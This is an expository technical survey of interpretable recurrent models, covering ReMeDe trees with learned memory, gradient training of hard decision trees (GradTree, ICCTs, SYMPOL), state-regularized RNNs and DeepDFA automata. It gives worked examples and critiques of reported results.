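A ReMeDe tree still mixes values less than a standard recurrent network, which also includes every old memory value in its weighted sum. A write to the tree's memory combines only the inputs, and the old value carries over unchanged. One memory value can influence another only through a split that a reader can see.

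Because the tree only ever adds to its memory, the value at step T is an exact sum over earlier steps:

$$m_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_{j(t)} \odot \tanh(W_{j(t)} x_t)$$

Here $j(t)$ is the leaf reached at step $t$ and $g_{j(t)}$ is its list of rounded gates. If a memory value is 0.9, a reader can trace it to, say, 0.7 from step 3 and 0.2 from step 8. This is a faithful record of how the value arose, but a reader can't use it to predict how the value would change if the input at step 3 were different. A different memory after step 3 might send step 8 to another leaf, with another weight or a gate of 0, so the total could change by more or less than 0.7.

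### The experiments

Marton and Schneider tested the design on five synthetic tasks with 10,000 sequences each. Four are the versions of sign recall, with delays of either five steps or three to seven. In the fifth, each sequence consists of blocks of 1s or -1s separated by zeros, and the model must output the previous block's sign throughout the current block, so it has to remember the old sign while reading the new one. For example, with blocks of length two, the correct output for the input -1, -1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 is 0, 0, 0, 0, -1, -1, 0, 0.

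The trees had a maximum depth of 6 and five memory values. For comparison, Marton and Schneider trained an LSTM with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, which has 48 hidden values and 48 memory cells. They tuned only the learning rates, ran each model five times and reported the average accuracy over all time steps. They also scored an informed guess, which gives the most probable output at each position.

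| Task | Informed guess | ReMeDe tree | LSTM | Average nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, fixed delay | 93.0% | 100% | 100% | 22.2 |
| Two channels, fixed delay | 93.0% | 100% | 100% | 20.2 |
| One channel, variable delay | 88.9% | 100% | 100% | 21.0 |
| Two channels, variable delay | 88.9% | 100% | 100% | 23.0 |
| Previous block | 87.7% | 100% | 100% | 43.8 |

The result shows that gradient-based training, which the next section explains, can learn a usable memory for a hard tree. This was not obvious in advance, because the memory holds nothing useful to test until the tree writes a useful value to it. The learned trees are also small, averaging between 20 and 44 nodes after Marton and Schneider removed redundant paths, compared with 127 in a full tree of depth 6.

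The tasks are too easy to rank the methods, because both models reached 100% in all five runs. The longest delay was seven steps, whereas the quotation-mark cell that Karpathy and colleagues found in an LSTM worked over about 230 characters. All the data were synthetic, and the LSTM was the only other trained model. Marton and Schneider present the study as a proof of concept and say they did not aim to set a benchmark.

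The ReMeDe tree experiments left out models with a memory window because the delay can, in principle, always be made longer than the window. However, the delays used are short enough for a window to cover. On the fixed-delay task with one channel, an ordinary decision tree with a window of six past inputs needs only two tests. It checks whether the current input is above 0.5 and, if so, whether the input six steps earlier was negative. This tree has five nodes, compared with an average of 22.2 for the ReMeDe tree. A memory would help when delays are long or not known in advance, but the experiments do not test such delays.

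The node count also understates how much a reader has to check. A binary tree with 43.8 nodes has about 22 leaves. With five memory values and one input, each leaf has five gates and five write weights, so a reader has to check about 110 gates, plus the weights wherever the gate is 1. The tree that Marton and Schneider draw and explain has only one memory value. They don't explain the larger trees that produced the accuracy figures in the same way, or test whether people can follow them.

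Another limit is that each leaf's output is fixed, so a tree with 22 leaves can output at most 22 different values. That is plenty for choosing between -1, 0 and 1 but crude for forecasting electricity demand. As future work, Marton and Schneider mention leaves that add a fixed amount to the previous output, so that the tree could follow a trend, and leaves that contain a small linear model.

### Earlier recurrent trees

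The term "recurrent decision tree" is older than ReMeDe Trees, but it used to refer to different designs. Chen, Le and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Online Smooth Predictors for Realtime Camera Planning using Recurrent Decision Trees*, trained trees to steer a broadcast camera at basketball games. Their trees take in recent player positions and the tree's own recent predictions. Each leaf holds a target angle $\bar{y}$, and the final prediction blends it with a forecast f based on the camera's recent movement:

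$$\hat{y} = \frac{\bar{y} + \lambda f}{1 + \lambda}$$

If the target is 10 degrees, the forecast is 4 degrees and $\lambda$ is 2, the camera turns to 6 degrees. A larger $\lambda$ makes the movement smoother and the corrections slower.

Output feedback suits camera control because the model needs the camera's last position to plan a smooth next move. It fails at sign recall because the correct output is 0 throughout the delay, so the fed-back outputs are the same whether the first number was positive or negative. Marton and Schneider treat output feedback as a form of memory window and put Chegini and Lucas's 2010 model for financial time series in the same group. This classification slightly understates what output feedback can do. In the parity task, the correct output at each step is the parity so far, which a tree can compute from its last output and the current bit for a string of any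 length. Output feedback therefore works as long-term memory when the model has to output the same information it needs to remember, while a separate memory can also hold information that the model doesn't output.

*Learning Decision Trees Recurrently Through Communication* (Alaniz, Marcos and colleagues, 2021) presents an image classifier that asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the animal has whiskers. An LSTM serves as the tree's memory and chooses each question based on the earlier answers, and a separate image network answers it. Each recurrent step moves one question down the tree for a single image, whereas a ReMeDe tree goes from root to leaf at every time step of a sequence.

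The LSTM does not prevent the model from being read as a decision tree, because after training the next question depends only on the answers so far. Alaniz and colleagues run the training images through the model and record each question as a node. This produces an ordinary decision tree that makes the same predictions from the same answers. Only the image network, which answers questions such as whether there are whiskers, remains opaque.

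Marton and Schneider also describe the reverse arrangement, a 2021 model by Ren and colleagues that first sorts cases with a decision tree and then trains a separate recurrent network for each leaf. A reader can see which network handles a case, but not what the network stores. Tree-structured switching systems, such as one that Nassar and colleagues proposed in 2018, are more similar to ReMeDe Trees, but their hidden state is discrete and some of their operations are probabilistic. Marton and Schneider therefore claim only that, as far as they know, no earlier recurrent tree fed back a continuous hidden state.

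### Trees for controllers with finite memory

Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) reach a similar structure in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, starting from controllers for agents that cannot observe everything that matters. In their running example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze but can sense only which directions are open, so several places look identical to it. A controller with a few memory states can tell these places apart by keeping track of what happened earlier. Existing software stores such a controller as large tables, one set for choosing actions and another for switching between memory states.

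Azeem and colleagues replace both sets of tables with decision trees that reproduce them exactly. As in a ReMeDe tree, readable tests control both the output and the memory, but here the memory takes one of a few discrete states, and the method rewrites a finished controller instead of learning one from examples.

In their case studies, Azeem and colleagues could easily turn the trees into English sentences that described the controller completely but did not explain it intuitively. In one case, the rules were to move south at first, then switch to east, north and west at various points, and a person had to work out that the agent was going in circles. The original tables were too large and unstructured to allow even that. A tree with memory poses the same difficulty, because each rule covers a single step and the behaviour unfolds over many. The sign-recall tree is easy to understand partly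 because it writes to its memory only once.

A second difficulty is that memory states can be hard to interpret. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) presents a tool that builds decision trees for controllers, including some whose goals involve order in time, such as visiting one place before another. Controllers with such goals need memory, so their trees test the memory state alongside the state of the system. The software that supplies the controllers labels memory states only with numbers, so a test such as "automaton state ≤ 2" has "hardly any interpretable meaning". The tree is correct and every split is simple, but a reader cannot tell what state 2 stands for. In a ReMeDe tree, a reader can recover the meaning of a memory value by looking at the leaves that write to it, as with the weight of 37.63 above. How well this works with five memory values and many writing leaves is an open question.

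### Work since 2025

As of December 2026, no published follow-up appears to test ReMeDe Trees on real data or compare them with a wider range of recurrent networks. Marton's thesis on gradient-trained trees covers tabular data and control tasks but lists recurrent trees only as a direction for future research. In *Soft Decision Tree classifier*, Shamir (2025) adds "short-term memory" to a soft tree by passing each node the outputs of its parent and grandparent, but nothing carries over from one time step to the next.

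*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) converts trained neural networks, including recurrent ones, into decision trees. The resulting tree uses the memory the network already learned, whereas a ReMeDe tree has to learn a memory that its own splits can use.

Marton and Schneider plan to improve accuracy with more elaborate gates, richer leaves and ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees. Each change would give a reader more to follow. An ensemble of 100 trees, each with its own five memory values, would carry 500 values from step to step, about ten times as many hidden values as the LSTM in their experiments.

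## Training hard decision trees by gradient descent

The sign-recall tree works because one leaf stores the sign of the first number and a split reads it six steps later. Standard tree-learning algorithms cannot find such a pair of leaf and split. The best-known, CART, builds a tree from the root down. It tries every input and threshold, keeps the split that best separates the correct outputs, and repeats the search within each half without revisiting earlier splits.

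In the sign-recall data, CART's row for step 1 would contain the input 0.3, the memory 0 and the correct output 0. The correct output is also 0 when the first number is -0.3, so nothing in the row indicates that the sign is worth storing. The memory column doesn't help either, because it contains only zeros until the tree writes something. Writing a value is also useless until a split uses it, so an algorithm that judges one split at a time finds neither the write nor the split. Someone could add a column with the right memory values and let CART learn from that, but they would have to solve the task first. Marton and Schneider write that no method based on CART or the similar C4.5 has yet included updates to an internal memory.

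Their trees build on GradTree, which adjusts all the splits and leaves of a tree together by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how much the error changes when that parameter moves slightly. Moving the threshold of a hard split slightly almost always leaves the error unchanged. Raising the bank's age threshold from 26.5 to 26.6, for example, changes no decision unless some applicant's age lies between the two.

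### A tree as a sum over its leaves

A full tree of depth d has $2^d$ leaves and $2^d - 1$ splits. GradTree writes it as

$$g(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{2^d} \lambda_l \prod_{j=1}^{d} s_{l,j}(x)$$

Here $\lambda_l$ is the output of leaf l, and $s_{l,j}$ is 1 if the input takes the branch towards that leaf at level j and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only for the leaf that the input reaches, so the sum equals that leaf's output.

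Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues illustrate this in *GradTree* with a tree of depth 2 and three inputs. The root tests whether $x_1 \geq 2.0$. If so, the next test is $x_3 \geq -1.2$; otherwise it is $x_2 \geq 0.9$. With r, a and b for the results of these three tests, the tree is

$$g = r a \lambda_1 + r(1-a)\lambda_2 + (1-r) b \lambda_3 + (1-r)(1-b)\lambda_4$$

The first three leaves output 0 and the last outputs 1. For the input (1.5, 0.4, -0.8), both r and b are 0, so the last product is 1 and the tree outputs 1.

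GradTree stores the splits in two matrices, each with one row per split and one column per input. One matrix holds scores and the other holds thresholds. In the example, the root's scores are (1.3, 0.2, 0.3) and its thresholds are (2.0, 0.3, 0.2). The hardmax function turns the highest score into 1 and the others into 0, which gives (1, 0, 0) and therefore the test $x_1 \geq 2.0$. The unused thresholds matter when training switches a split to another input. If each split had only one threshold, a bank's tree that switched a split from balance to age would at first compare applicants' ages with the balance threshold of 10,354.5.

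If $\iota$ is the row of scores after hardmax and $\tau$ the row of thresholds, the result of the split is

$$s = \text{round}(\sigma(\iota \cdot x - \iota \cdot \tau))$$

At the root, the difference is 1.5 - 2.0 = -0.5. The sigmoid of -0.5 is 0.38, which rounds to 0, so the input takes the "no" branch. Rounding the sigmoid always gives the same result as an ordinary threshold test.

### A substitute slope for a hard split

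The rounding step still has a slope of zero. GradTree handles this with a straight-through estimator, which rounds as usual when computing the output but treats the rounding as having a slope of 1 when computing the gradient. The combined slope is then that of the sigmoid, which at -0.5 is 0.38 × 0.62, or about 0.235.

Suppose the correct output for (1.5, 0.4, -0.8) is 0 instead of 1, and the error is half the squared difference. The gradient for the root's threshold has three factors:

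- The slope of the error with respect to the output is 1 - 0 = 1.
- The output would change from 1 to 0 on the root's other branch, so its slope with respect to r is -1.
- A higher threshold makes "yes" less likely, so the substitute slope of r with respect to the threshold is -0.235.

Their product is 0.235. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the threshold falls from 2.0 to 1.88. The input still takes the "no" branch, and the output is wrong. If everything else stays fixed, the next steps lower the threshold to 1.76, 1.64, 1.51 and 1.39. The fifth step takes it below 1.5, and the output changes to 0. The true slope was zero before each step, so ordinary gradient descent would never have moved the threshold.

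The slope of the sigmoid shrinks with distance from the threshold, from 0.235 at a distance of 0.5 to 0.007 at a distance of 5. Inputs close to the threshold therefore influence it most. For the same reason, a bank has to rescale balances before training, because most balances lie hundreds or thousands of units from any threshold and would otherwise produce no gradient.

GradTree treats hardmax the same way, so the scores of unselected inputs can also change. To bring the forward and backward calculations closer together, it first applies entmax, which turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and sets small weights to exactly zero. Marton also tried Gumbel-Softmax, which makes discrete choices at random during training. It consistently did worse, and he argues that a random choice near the root disrupts everything below it.

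Training all the splits together can find trees that CART misses. On a small set of Titanic passengers, CART's tree classified 85% correctly and GradTree's classified 100%. In Marton and colleagues' larger benchmark, GradTree had the best average score on 13 of 22 two-class datasets and CART on 6, although many of the gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. Training hard trees by gradient descent therefore seems to sacrifice little or no accuracy on ordinary tabular data.

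### Sending errors back through time

Marton and Schneider train the memory with backpropagation through time, the usual method for recurrent networks. It treats the tree's runs at all time steps as one calculation and computes gradients from the last step back to the first.

Suppose that early in training a sequence opens with -0.3, the leaf at step 1 writes to memory with a weight w of 1, and nothing is written during the delay. The memory becomes tanh(-0.3) = -0.29 and stays there. At the trigger, a split asks whether the memory is at least -0.5. It is, so the tree outputs +1, but the correct answer is -1. The gradient for the write weight is

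$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w} = 2 \times 2 \times 0.247 \times 1 \times (-0.275) = -0.27$$

The first 2 is the slope of the error, and the second is the difference between the outputs of the two leaves. The 0.247 is the substitute slope of the split. The factor is 1 for the delay because the memory doesn't change during it, and -0.275 is the effect of w on the stored value. Since the product is negative, gradient descent raises w, which moves the stored value further below zero, towards the correct side of the threshold. The error at step 7 has changed a weight used at step 1, although the training data include no label for the memory's contents.

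The gates also use a straight-through estimator. A closed gate can reopen because its own parameter still receives a gradient, but the write weights behind it receive none. This probably explains the idle weight of -1.63 in the delay leaf of the published sign-recall tree. The useful weight in that tree is 37.63, which is so large that training on a sequence that starts with -0.3 barely changes it, because the slope of tanh there is less than one billionth. Only sequences that start very close to zero can still change it much.

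### Training a soft tree and hardening it afterwards

An older approach trains a soft tree, which has true gradients and so needs no substitute, and converts it to a hard tree after training. The conversion usually keeps only the input with the largest absolute weight at each split and sends each case down one branch.

Take a soft split on a machine's temperature and vibration, both in standard units:

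$$p = \sigma(1.0 \times \text{temperature} + 0.9 \times \text{vibration} - 1.0)$$

Temperature has the larger weight, so the hardened split asks only whether temperature is above 1.0.

| Temperature | Vibration | Soft weight on "yes" | Hardened split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.66 | no |
| 1.3 | -1.5 | 0.26 | yes |

Hardening reverses both decisions because it discards an input that mattered almost as much as the one it keeps. Even when each split uses a single input, sending each case down only one branch can change the answer, as it did for the applicant in the soft version of the bank's tree.

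In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues measured how much performance soft trees lose when hardened. Their own interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs) choose actions such as steering angles. Like GradTree, ICCTs use hard splits on single inputs throughout training, with a straight-through estimator for the gradients. The table compares ICCTs with soft trees that have the same number of leaves, before and after the soft trees are hardened. Higher rewards are better.

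| Task | Soft tree | Soft tree after hardening | ICCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000.0 | 84.0 | 1,000.0 |
| Lunar lander | 289.0 | -126.6 | 300.5 |
| Lane keeping | 469.7 | -39,826.4 | 476.6 |
| Single-lane ring road | 120.1 | 97.9 | 120.7 |
| Multi-lane ring road | 1,243.8 | 639.6 | 1,248.6 |
| Figure-eight road | 1,010.9 | 245.5 | 994.1 |

Since the ICCTs did about as well as the soft trees, hard splits on single inputs were good enough for these tasks. The hardened trees failed because their weights were trained for a different kind of split. However, each leaf in this comparison contains a linear formula over all the inputs, which is harder to read than a fixed action. With fixed actions and 32 leaves, an ICCT scored 192.4 on lunar lander.

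### SYMPOL

SYMPOL applies GradTree to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) introduced SYMPOL in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, and Marton's thesis reports the same experiments. A neural network estimates future rewards to guide training, but a hard tree alone chooses the actions, so the tree is a complete description of the policy.

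The experiments compare SYMPOL with a hardened soft tree and with trees that imitate a trained neural network. Each cell below shows the reward of the trained model, followed by the reward of the tree that people would read and use.

| Task | SYMPOL | Soft tree, then hardened | Network, then tree of depth 5 | Network, then tree of depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 → 500 | 500 → 128 | 500 → 446 | 500 → 476 |
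| Acrobot | -79 → -80 | -89 → -205 | -71 → -97 | -71 → -75 |
| Lunar lander | -9 → -57 | -91 → -221 | 256 → -197 | 256 → -150 |
| Mountain car | 87 → 94 | -4 → -10 | 95 → 97 | 95 → 96 |
| Pendulum | -305 → -323 | -295 → -1,343 | -169 → -1,251 | -169 → -854 |
| Average nodes in final tree | 50.5 | 16.5 | 60.3 | 291.6 |

Marton and colleagues use the term "information loss" for the drop from the first number to the second. They summarise it with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. Values above 0.8 count as large. The average Cohen's d was 3.1 for hardened soft trees, 3.4 and 2.5 for the imitating trees, and -0.02 for SYMPOL.

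SYMPOL's average looks better than its results on individual tasks because its value of -1.04 on mountain car, where the test reward was higher than the validation reward, largely cancels out values between 0 and 0.47 on four other tasks. But SYMPOL doesn't convert its tree, so these differences can only come from testing on different episodes. The neural network's reward also dropped without any conversion, from 256 to 241 on lunar lander.

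A small tree that avoids conversion loss can still perform worse than a network. On lunar lander, SYMPOL's tree scored -57 in testing, while the network scored 241. Marton suggests that axis-aligned trees suit tasks with categories better than tasks governed by physics. In one grid world with lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953, compared with 0.760 for the network and 0.799 for the deeper imitating tree. In simpler grid worlds, the imitating trees did about as well as SYMPOL.

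SYMPOL's trees take only the current state of the task as input. They are good evidence that gradient descent can train a useful hard tree, but they were not trained to remember earlier states.

### Trees that output short plans

*Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (Hirota, Sane and Paleja, 2026) extends ICCTs to output the next ten actions at every step instead of one, so a person watching the system can see its planned actions in advance.

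They train these plans in two ways. In temporal prediction, the system carries out only the first action, and training optimizes the other nine outputs to predict the tree's later actions. In temporal ensemble, the system carries out a weighted average of the actions for the current moment from its last ten plans. The newest plan has a weight of about 26%, and older plans have lower weights.

Training the trees from scratch gave uneven results. Hirota and colleagues got better results with a warm start. They trained a large neural network, used CART to build a tree that imitated it, and then continued training the tree by gradient descent. The table shows the results for temporal prediction, averaged over three runs, with the number of parameters in brackets.

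| Task | Small neural network | Tree trained from scratch | Tree with warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 193.3 (650) | 162.2 (329) | 195.5 (278) |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 (522) | 1,000 (110) | 1,000 (110) |
| Lunar lander | 294.6 (756) | 297.0 (374) | 294.3 (374) |
| Lunar lander with wind and noise | 273.2 (756) | 229.2 (506) | 246.2 (573) |

The warm-started trees matched the networks on three of the four tasks. The parameter reduction of up to 80% that Hirota and colleagues advertise comes from the inverted pendulum, the easiest task. On the windy lander, where the tree performed worse than the network, it had only 24% fewer parameters.

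The parameter counts are also a poor measure of readability. The final trees for the ordinary lander have two leaves, and each leaf contains 180 coefficients of linear formulas, nine for each of two engine controls at each of ten steps. Only 14 of the 374 parameters belong to the split. A reader can easily see when the tree switches from one leaf to the other, but not why the formulas in either leaf land the craft.

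The plans can still be useful as warnings. Hirota and colleagues simulated the planned actions during 100 landings in wind and recorded whether they led to a crash. Of the 96 landings that produced a prediction, 17 ended in a crash. The simulation predicted 15 of these crashes, typically about seven steps ahead, but it also predicted a crash in 29 of the 79 safe landings.

Planning ahead does not give the tree a learned memory. Its only input is the current state, and with temporal prediction nothing carries over to the next step. Temporal ensemble keeps old plans but discards each one after ten steps, like a memory window.

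### Where training breaks down

The straight-through gradient is biased, meaning it differs systematically from the true slope of the error. In the worked example, lowering the root's threshold to 1.39 corrected one case, but it would also reroute every other case with $x_1$ between 1.39 and 2.0. The gradient accounts for those cases only through the smooth sigmoid, so a step meant to reduce the error can increase it. The gradient is even less informative about which input to test. Marton notes that at best it indicates whether the current input suits a split, not which input would be next best, so training has to find good inputs partly by trial and error.

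Tree size is another limit, because each extra level doubles the number of leaves and every split needs a score and a threshold for every input. With 100 inputs, the score and threshold matrices together hold about 205,000 numbers at depth 10 and 210 million at depth 20. Marton says that trees deeper than 10 levels are difficult to train, which rules out long, narrow trees that capture one complicated rule. A tree with memory adds a column for each memory value and repeats the calculation at every time step.

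Long sequences bring back the vanishing and exploding gradients of recurrent networks. In the write-weight example, the delay contributed a factor of exactly 1 because the memory did not change. But the memory can also affect which leaf the tree reaches, and therefore what it writes next. If a split on a memory value chooses between two writes, the factor for that step is

$$\frac{\partial m_t}{\partial m_{t-1}} = 1 + \sigma' \times (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})$$

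where $\sigma'$ is the substitute slope of the split and the u terms are the amounts that the two leaves would add to the memory. With a slope of 0.25 and a difference of 1, the factor is 1.25. Over five steps the gradient grows about threefold, but over 100 steps it grows about five billionfold. With a difference of -1, it practically disappears. Marton and Schneider's delays were too short to reveal how serious this problem is.

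Training can also be unstable, because a change near the root sends cases to branches trained on different ones. To counter this, SYMPOL collects more experience before each update as training goes on and averages gradients over larger batches. When Marton and colleagues kept the batch size fixed, the reward on mountain car fell from 94 to -1,819. Hirota and colleagues also found that trees trained from scratch could depend on the random seed, which sets the starting values.

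GradTree deals with bad starting values by trying several and keeping the one that performs best on validation data. Marton and Schneider searched over 60 learning-rate settings for each task but don't report how often training failed with the settings they rejected.

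## Recurrent networks whose state is finite or split into parts

Hard splits make a tree readable, but training them requires surrogate gradients. Another option is to keep a recurrent network, which ordinary gradient descent can train, and restrict its hidden state. State-regularized networks and DeepDFA push the state towards a small set of values, so the trained network behaves like a finite automaton. ParaRNN keeps the state continuous but splits it into small parts that update separately.

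### Pulling the state towards learned centres

Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, add one stage to an ordinary recurrent cell. The cell computes a provisional state $u_t$ from the previous state and the input. The network then compares $u_t$ with k centres $s_1, \dots, s_k$, which are points in the same space as the hidden state. Training adjusts the centres along with the other weights. The new hidden state is a weighted average of the centres:

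$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot s_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(u_t \cdot s_j / \tau)}, \qquad h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i s_i$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much of the weight goes to the best-matching centre. Suppose the centres are (2, 0) and (0, 2) and the provisional state is (0.9, 0.2). The products $u_t \cdot s_i$ are 1.8 and 0.4. At a temperature of 1 the first centre gets a weight of 0.80, and the new state is (1.60, 0.40). At 0.25 the weight is 0.996, and the state lies almost exactly on the first centre.

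Wang and Niepert prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the network becomes equivalent to a finite automaton whose states are the centres. The proof requires the hidden state to be the network's only memory. This is true of the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, but not of the LSTM itself, which also has memory cells that bypass the centres.

They extract the transition table by running the network on many sequences and recording the centre with the highest weight at each step. For each centre and input symbol, they count how often each next centre follows and keep the most frequent one. If centre 3 and the symbol 1 lead to centre 7 in 980 cases and to centre 2 in 20, the table lists centre 7. The 20 exceptions would mean that the state carried information missing from the table. Such exceptions are possible because the experiments used a temperature of 1,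 where the theorem does not guarantee an exact match.

The first test used the Tomita grammars, seven small sets of rules for accepting or rejecting strings of two symbols. Wang and Niepert trained a state-regularized GRU with 50 centres on the five grammars that a plain GRU had learned perfectly within an hour. For all five, they recovered the smallest correct automaton, so most of the 50 centres went unused. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) instead clustered the states of ordinary networks after training, and the clusters matched the true automaton states perfectly in 58% of experiments.

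### When the memory moves elsewhere

A finite automaton cannot match brackets nested to any depth, so Wang and Niepert used LSTMs for this task. They trained the networks on nesting depths of up to 5 and tested them on depths of 10 to 20. With 22,000 training strings, a plain LSTM misclassified 33.4% of test strings of up to 100 symbols. Adding five centres reduced the error to 25.5%, and also adding peephole connections, which let the gates depend on the memory cells, reduced it to 0.1%. With about 1,000 training strings, the LSTM with both additions misclassified 18.9%.

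In the successful network, the hidden state used two main centres, one for "accept" and one for "reject", while a memory cell counted the open brackets. The centres helped the network generalise by moving the counting into the cell. But a transition table for the two centres would omit the count that decides between them, so a reader has to interpret the cell separately.

In *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022) also tried versions that use a single centre instead of blending several. They tested these versions on classifying film reviews as positive or negative and on recognising handwritten digits read one pixel at a time. The table gives test errors with 10 centres for reviews and 100 for digits.

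| Model | Film reviews | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10.1% | 2.3% |
| LSTM with peepholes | 10.3% | 1.5% |
| With peepholes and blended centres | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| With peepholes and a single centre | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| With peepholes and a randomly sampled centre | 11.0% | 6.7% |

Only the blended version, whose state can lie anywhere between the centres, beat the plain LSTM on both tasks. On the digits, a state-regularized GRU, which has no memory cells to bypass the centres, had an error of 13.6% and did not converge in the same number of training passes. The clean automata from the Tomita grammars therefore do not carry over to these tasks, where accuracy depended on memory that the centres do not describe.

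The centres have no labels, so Wang and colleagues interpret each one by listing the words most likely to lead to it. In a film-review model with five centres, "loved" and "realistic" led to one centre and "worst" and "terrible" to another, which suggests that the two represent positive and negative opinions. The words "not", "or", "italian" and "never" led to a third. They acknowledge that only some centres are meaningful. A full table would also be long, with about 200,000 entries for their newsgroup classifier, which has 20 centres and a vocabulary of 10,003 words.

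### A probabilistic automaton that hardens

Umili and Capobianco (2024), in *DeepDFA*, replace the recurrent cell with a trainable automaton. The state $h_t$ is a list of probabilities, one for each automaton state, and every input symbol has its own transition matrix:

$$h_t = h_{t-1}\, T[x_t], \qquad y_t = h_t v, \qquad T = \text{softmax}(\theta / \tau)$$

Each row of $T$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to every other. The vector $v$ gives the probability that each state accepts the string. Training adjusts the scores $\theta$ and a second set of scores that determines $v$.

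Parity needs two states, "even" and "odd". Halfway through training, the matrices might be

$$T[0] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T[1] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row and column stand for "even". The model starts with $h_0 = (1, 0)$. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the probability of "odd" after each bit is 0.9, 0.82, 0.244 and 0.705. The model ends with a higher probability on the right answer, odd, but the probability of the correct state falls with every bit because each transition moves some probability to the wrong state.

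The entries 0.9 and 0.1 come from scores of about 2.2 and 0 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature while leaving the scores alone reduces the leak:

| Temperature | Larger entry in each row | Probability of correct parity, 4 bits | Probability of correct parity, 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.705 | 0.506 |
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.953 | 0.806 |
| 0.25 | 0.9998 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

As the temperature approaches zero, every entry approaches 0 or 1, and the matrices become the parity automaton's transition table. This hardening helps only if the larger entry in each row is already the correct one. If training had left a row at 0.45 for the correct state and 0.55 for the wrong one, lowering the temperature would push the wrong state's entry toward 1.

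Umili and Capobianco multiply the temperature by 0.999 after each pass through the data, for at most 200 passes, so it falls only from 1 to about 0.82. Most of the hardening must therefore come from training, which pushes the scores apart. They then extract the automaton at a temperature close to zero and merge equivalent states with a standard algorithm. Their accuracy figures are for this final automaton, which is the model people would read.

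The table compares DeepDFA with exact search for the smallest automaton that fits the data, and with an automaton extracted from an LSTM or GRU after ordinary training. All test strings were longer than the training strings. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the average number of states.

| Target automaton | DeepDFA | Extracted after training | Exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita grammar 6 (3 states) | 100%, 3 | 91.1%, 171 | 100%, 3 |
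| Random, 20 states, 3 symbols | 99.9%, 19 | 69.5%, 390 | 100%, 18 |
| Random, 30 states, 3 symbols | 100%, 28 | 61.7%, 373 | ran out of memory |
| Same size, 1% of labels wrong | 98.7%, 55 | 60.4%, 339 | ran out of memory |

DeepDFA also found the correct number of states for the other six Tomita grammars. The results for random automata without label errors average only the best five of ten runs, so they overstate how well both learned methods typically perform. The comparison doesn't include the accuracy of the LSTMs and GRUs before extraction, so readers can't tell whether DeepDFA classifies strings better than an ordinary recurrent network.

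DeepDFA produces a complete diagram, but the user has to choose the maximum number of states before training. For one random 20-state target, the best results required a maximum of at least 70 states. Errors in the data also make the diagram larger. An automaton with 55 states and three symbols has 165 transitions, and its states have no names.

### From learned automata to known rules and proofs

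Later work on DeepDFA has mostly supplied the automaton instead of learning it. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, fix the transition matrices to match a known rule and train a separate network to recognise the symbols in images. One rule, for a game inspired by Minecraft, requires an agent to collect a pickaxe and a gem in any order before going to a door, and to avoid lava throughout. They report that DeepDFA outperforms LSTMs, GRUs and Transformers on image sequences and in reinforcement learning. Part of that advantage may come from being given the rule, which networks trained only on data have to learn.

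The rule is readable because people wrote it, but the image network remains opaque. If the network mistakes lava for a door, the automaton will work as specified but follow the wrong transition. *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025) likewise uses DeepDFA to encode known rules about the order of events.

Two papers from 2026 use finite states in training in other ways. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* trains a simple recurrent network so that its hidden states behave more like the states of a finite machine. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* fits a network with discrete memory to the actions of a trained recurrent controller, so the network is a surrogate for that controller.

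*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) extends learned transition matrices to a controller that moves around an unlimited grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Because the grid stores the data, the controller can stay small and still handle tasks that a finite automaton cannot. It learns from recordings of an expert program that show every symbol read, symbol written and move, but not the program's internal state. These recordings provide much more information than the single label per string that DeepDFA learns from.

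One version of the controller uses probabilities, as DeepDFA does, and adds a penalty of $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$ for each list of probabilities. The penalty is 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), 0.18 for (0.9, 0.1) and zero for (1, 0), so increasing its weight during training makes the transitions more nearly deterministic. Choosing the most probable option in each list then gives a discrete controller.

Papazov and colleagues trained controllers on additions of binary numbers with at most 3 digits and multiplications with at most 5. Many of the probabilistic controllers made no errors in tests with up to 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication. GPT-6 Astra generated proofs that the discrete controllers are correct for numbers of any length, and the researchers checked them. Another proof covers a controller that can simulate every binary Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited storage.

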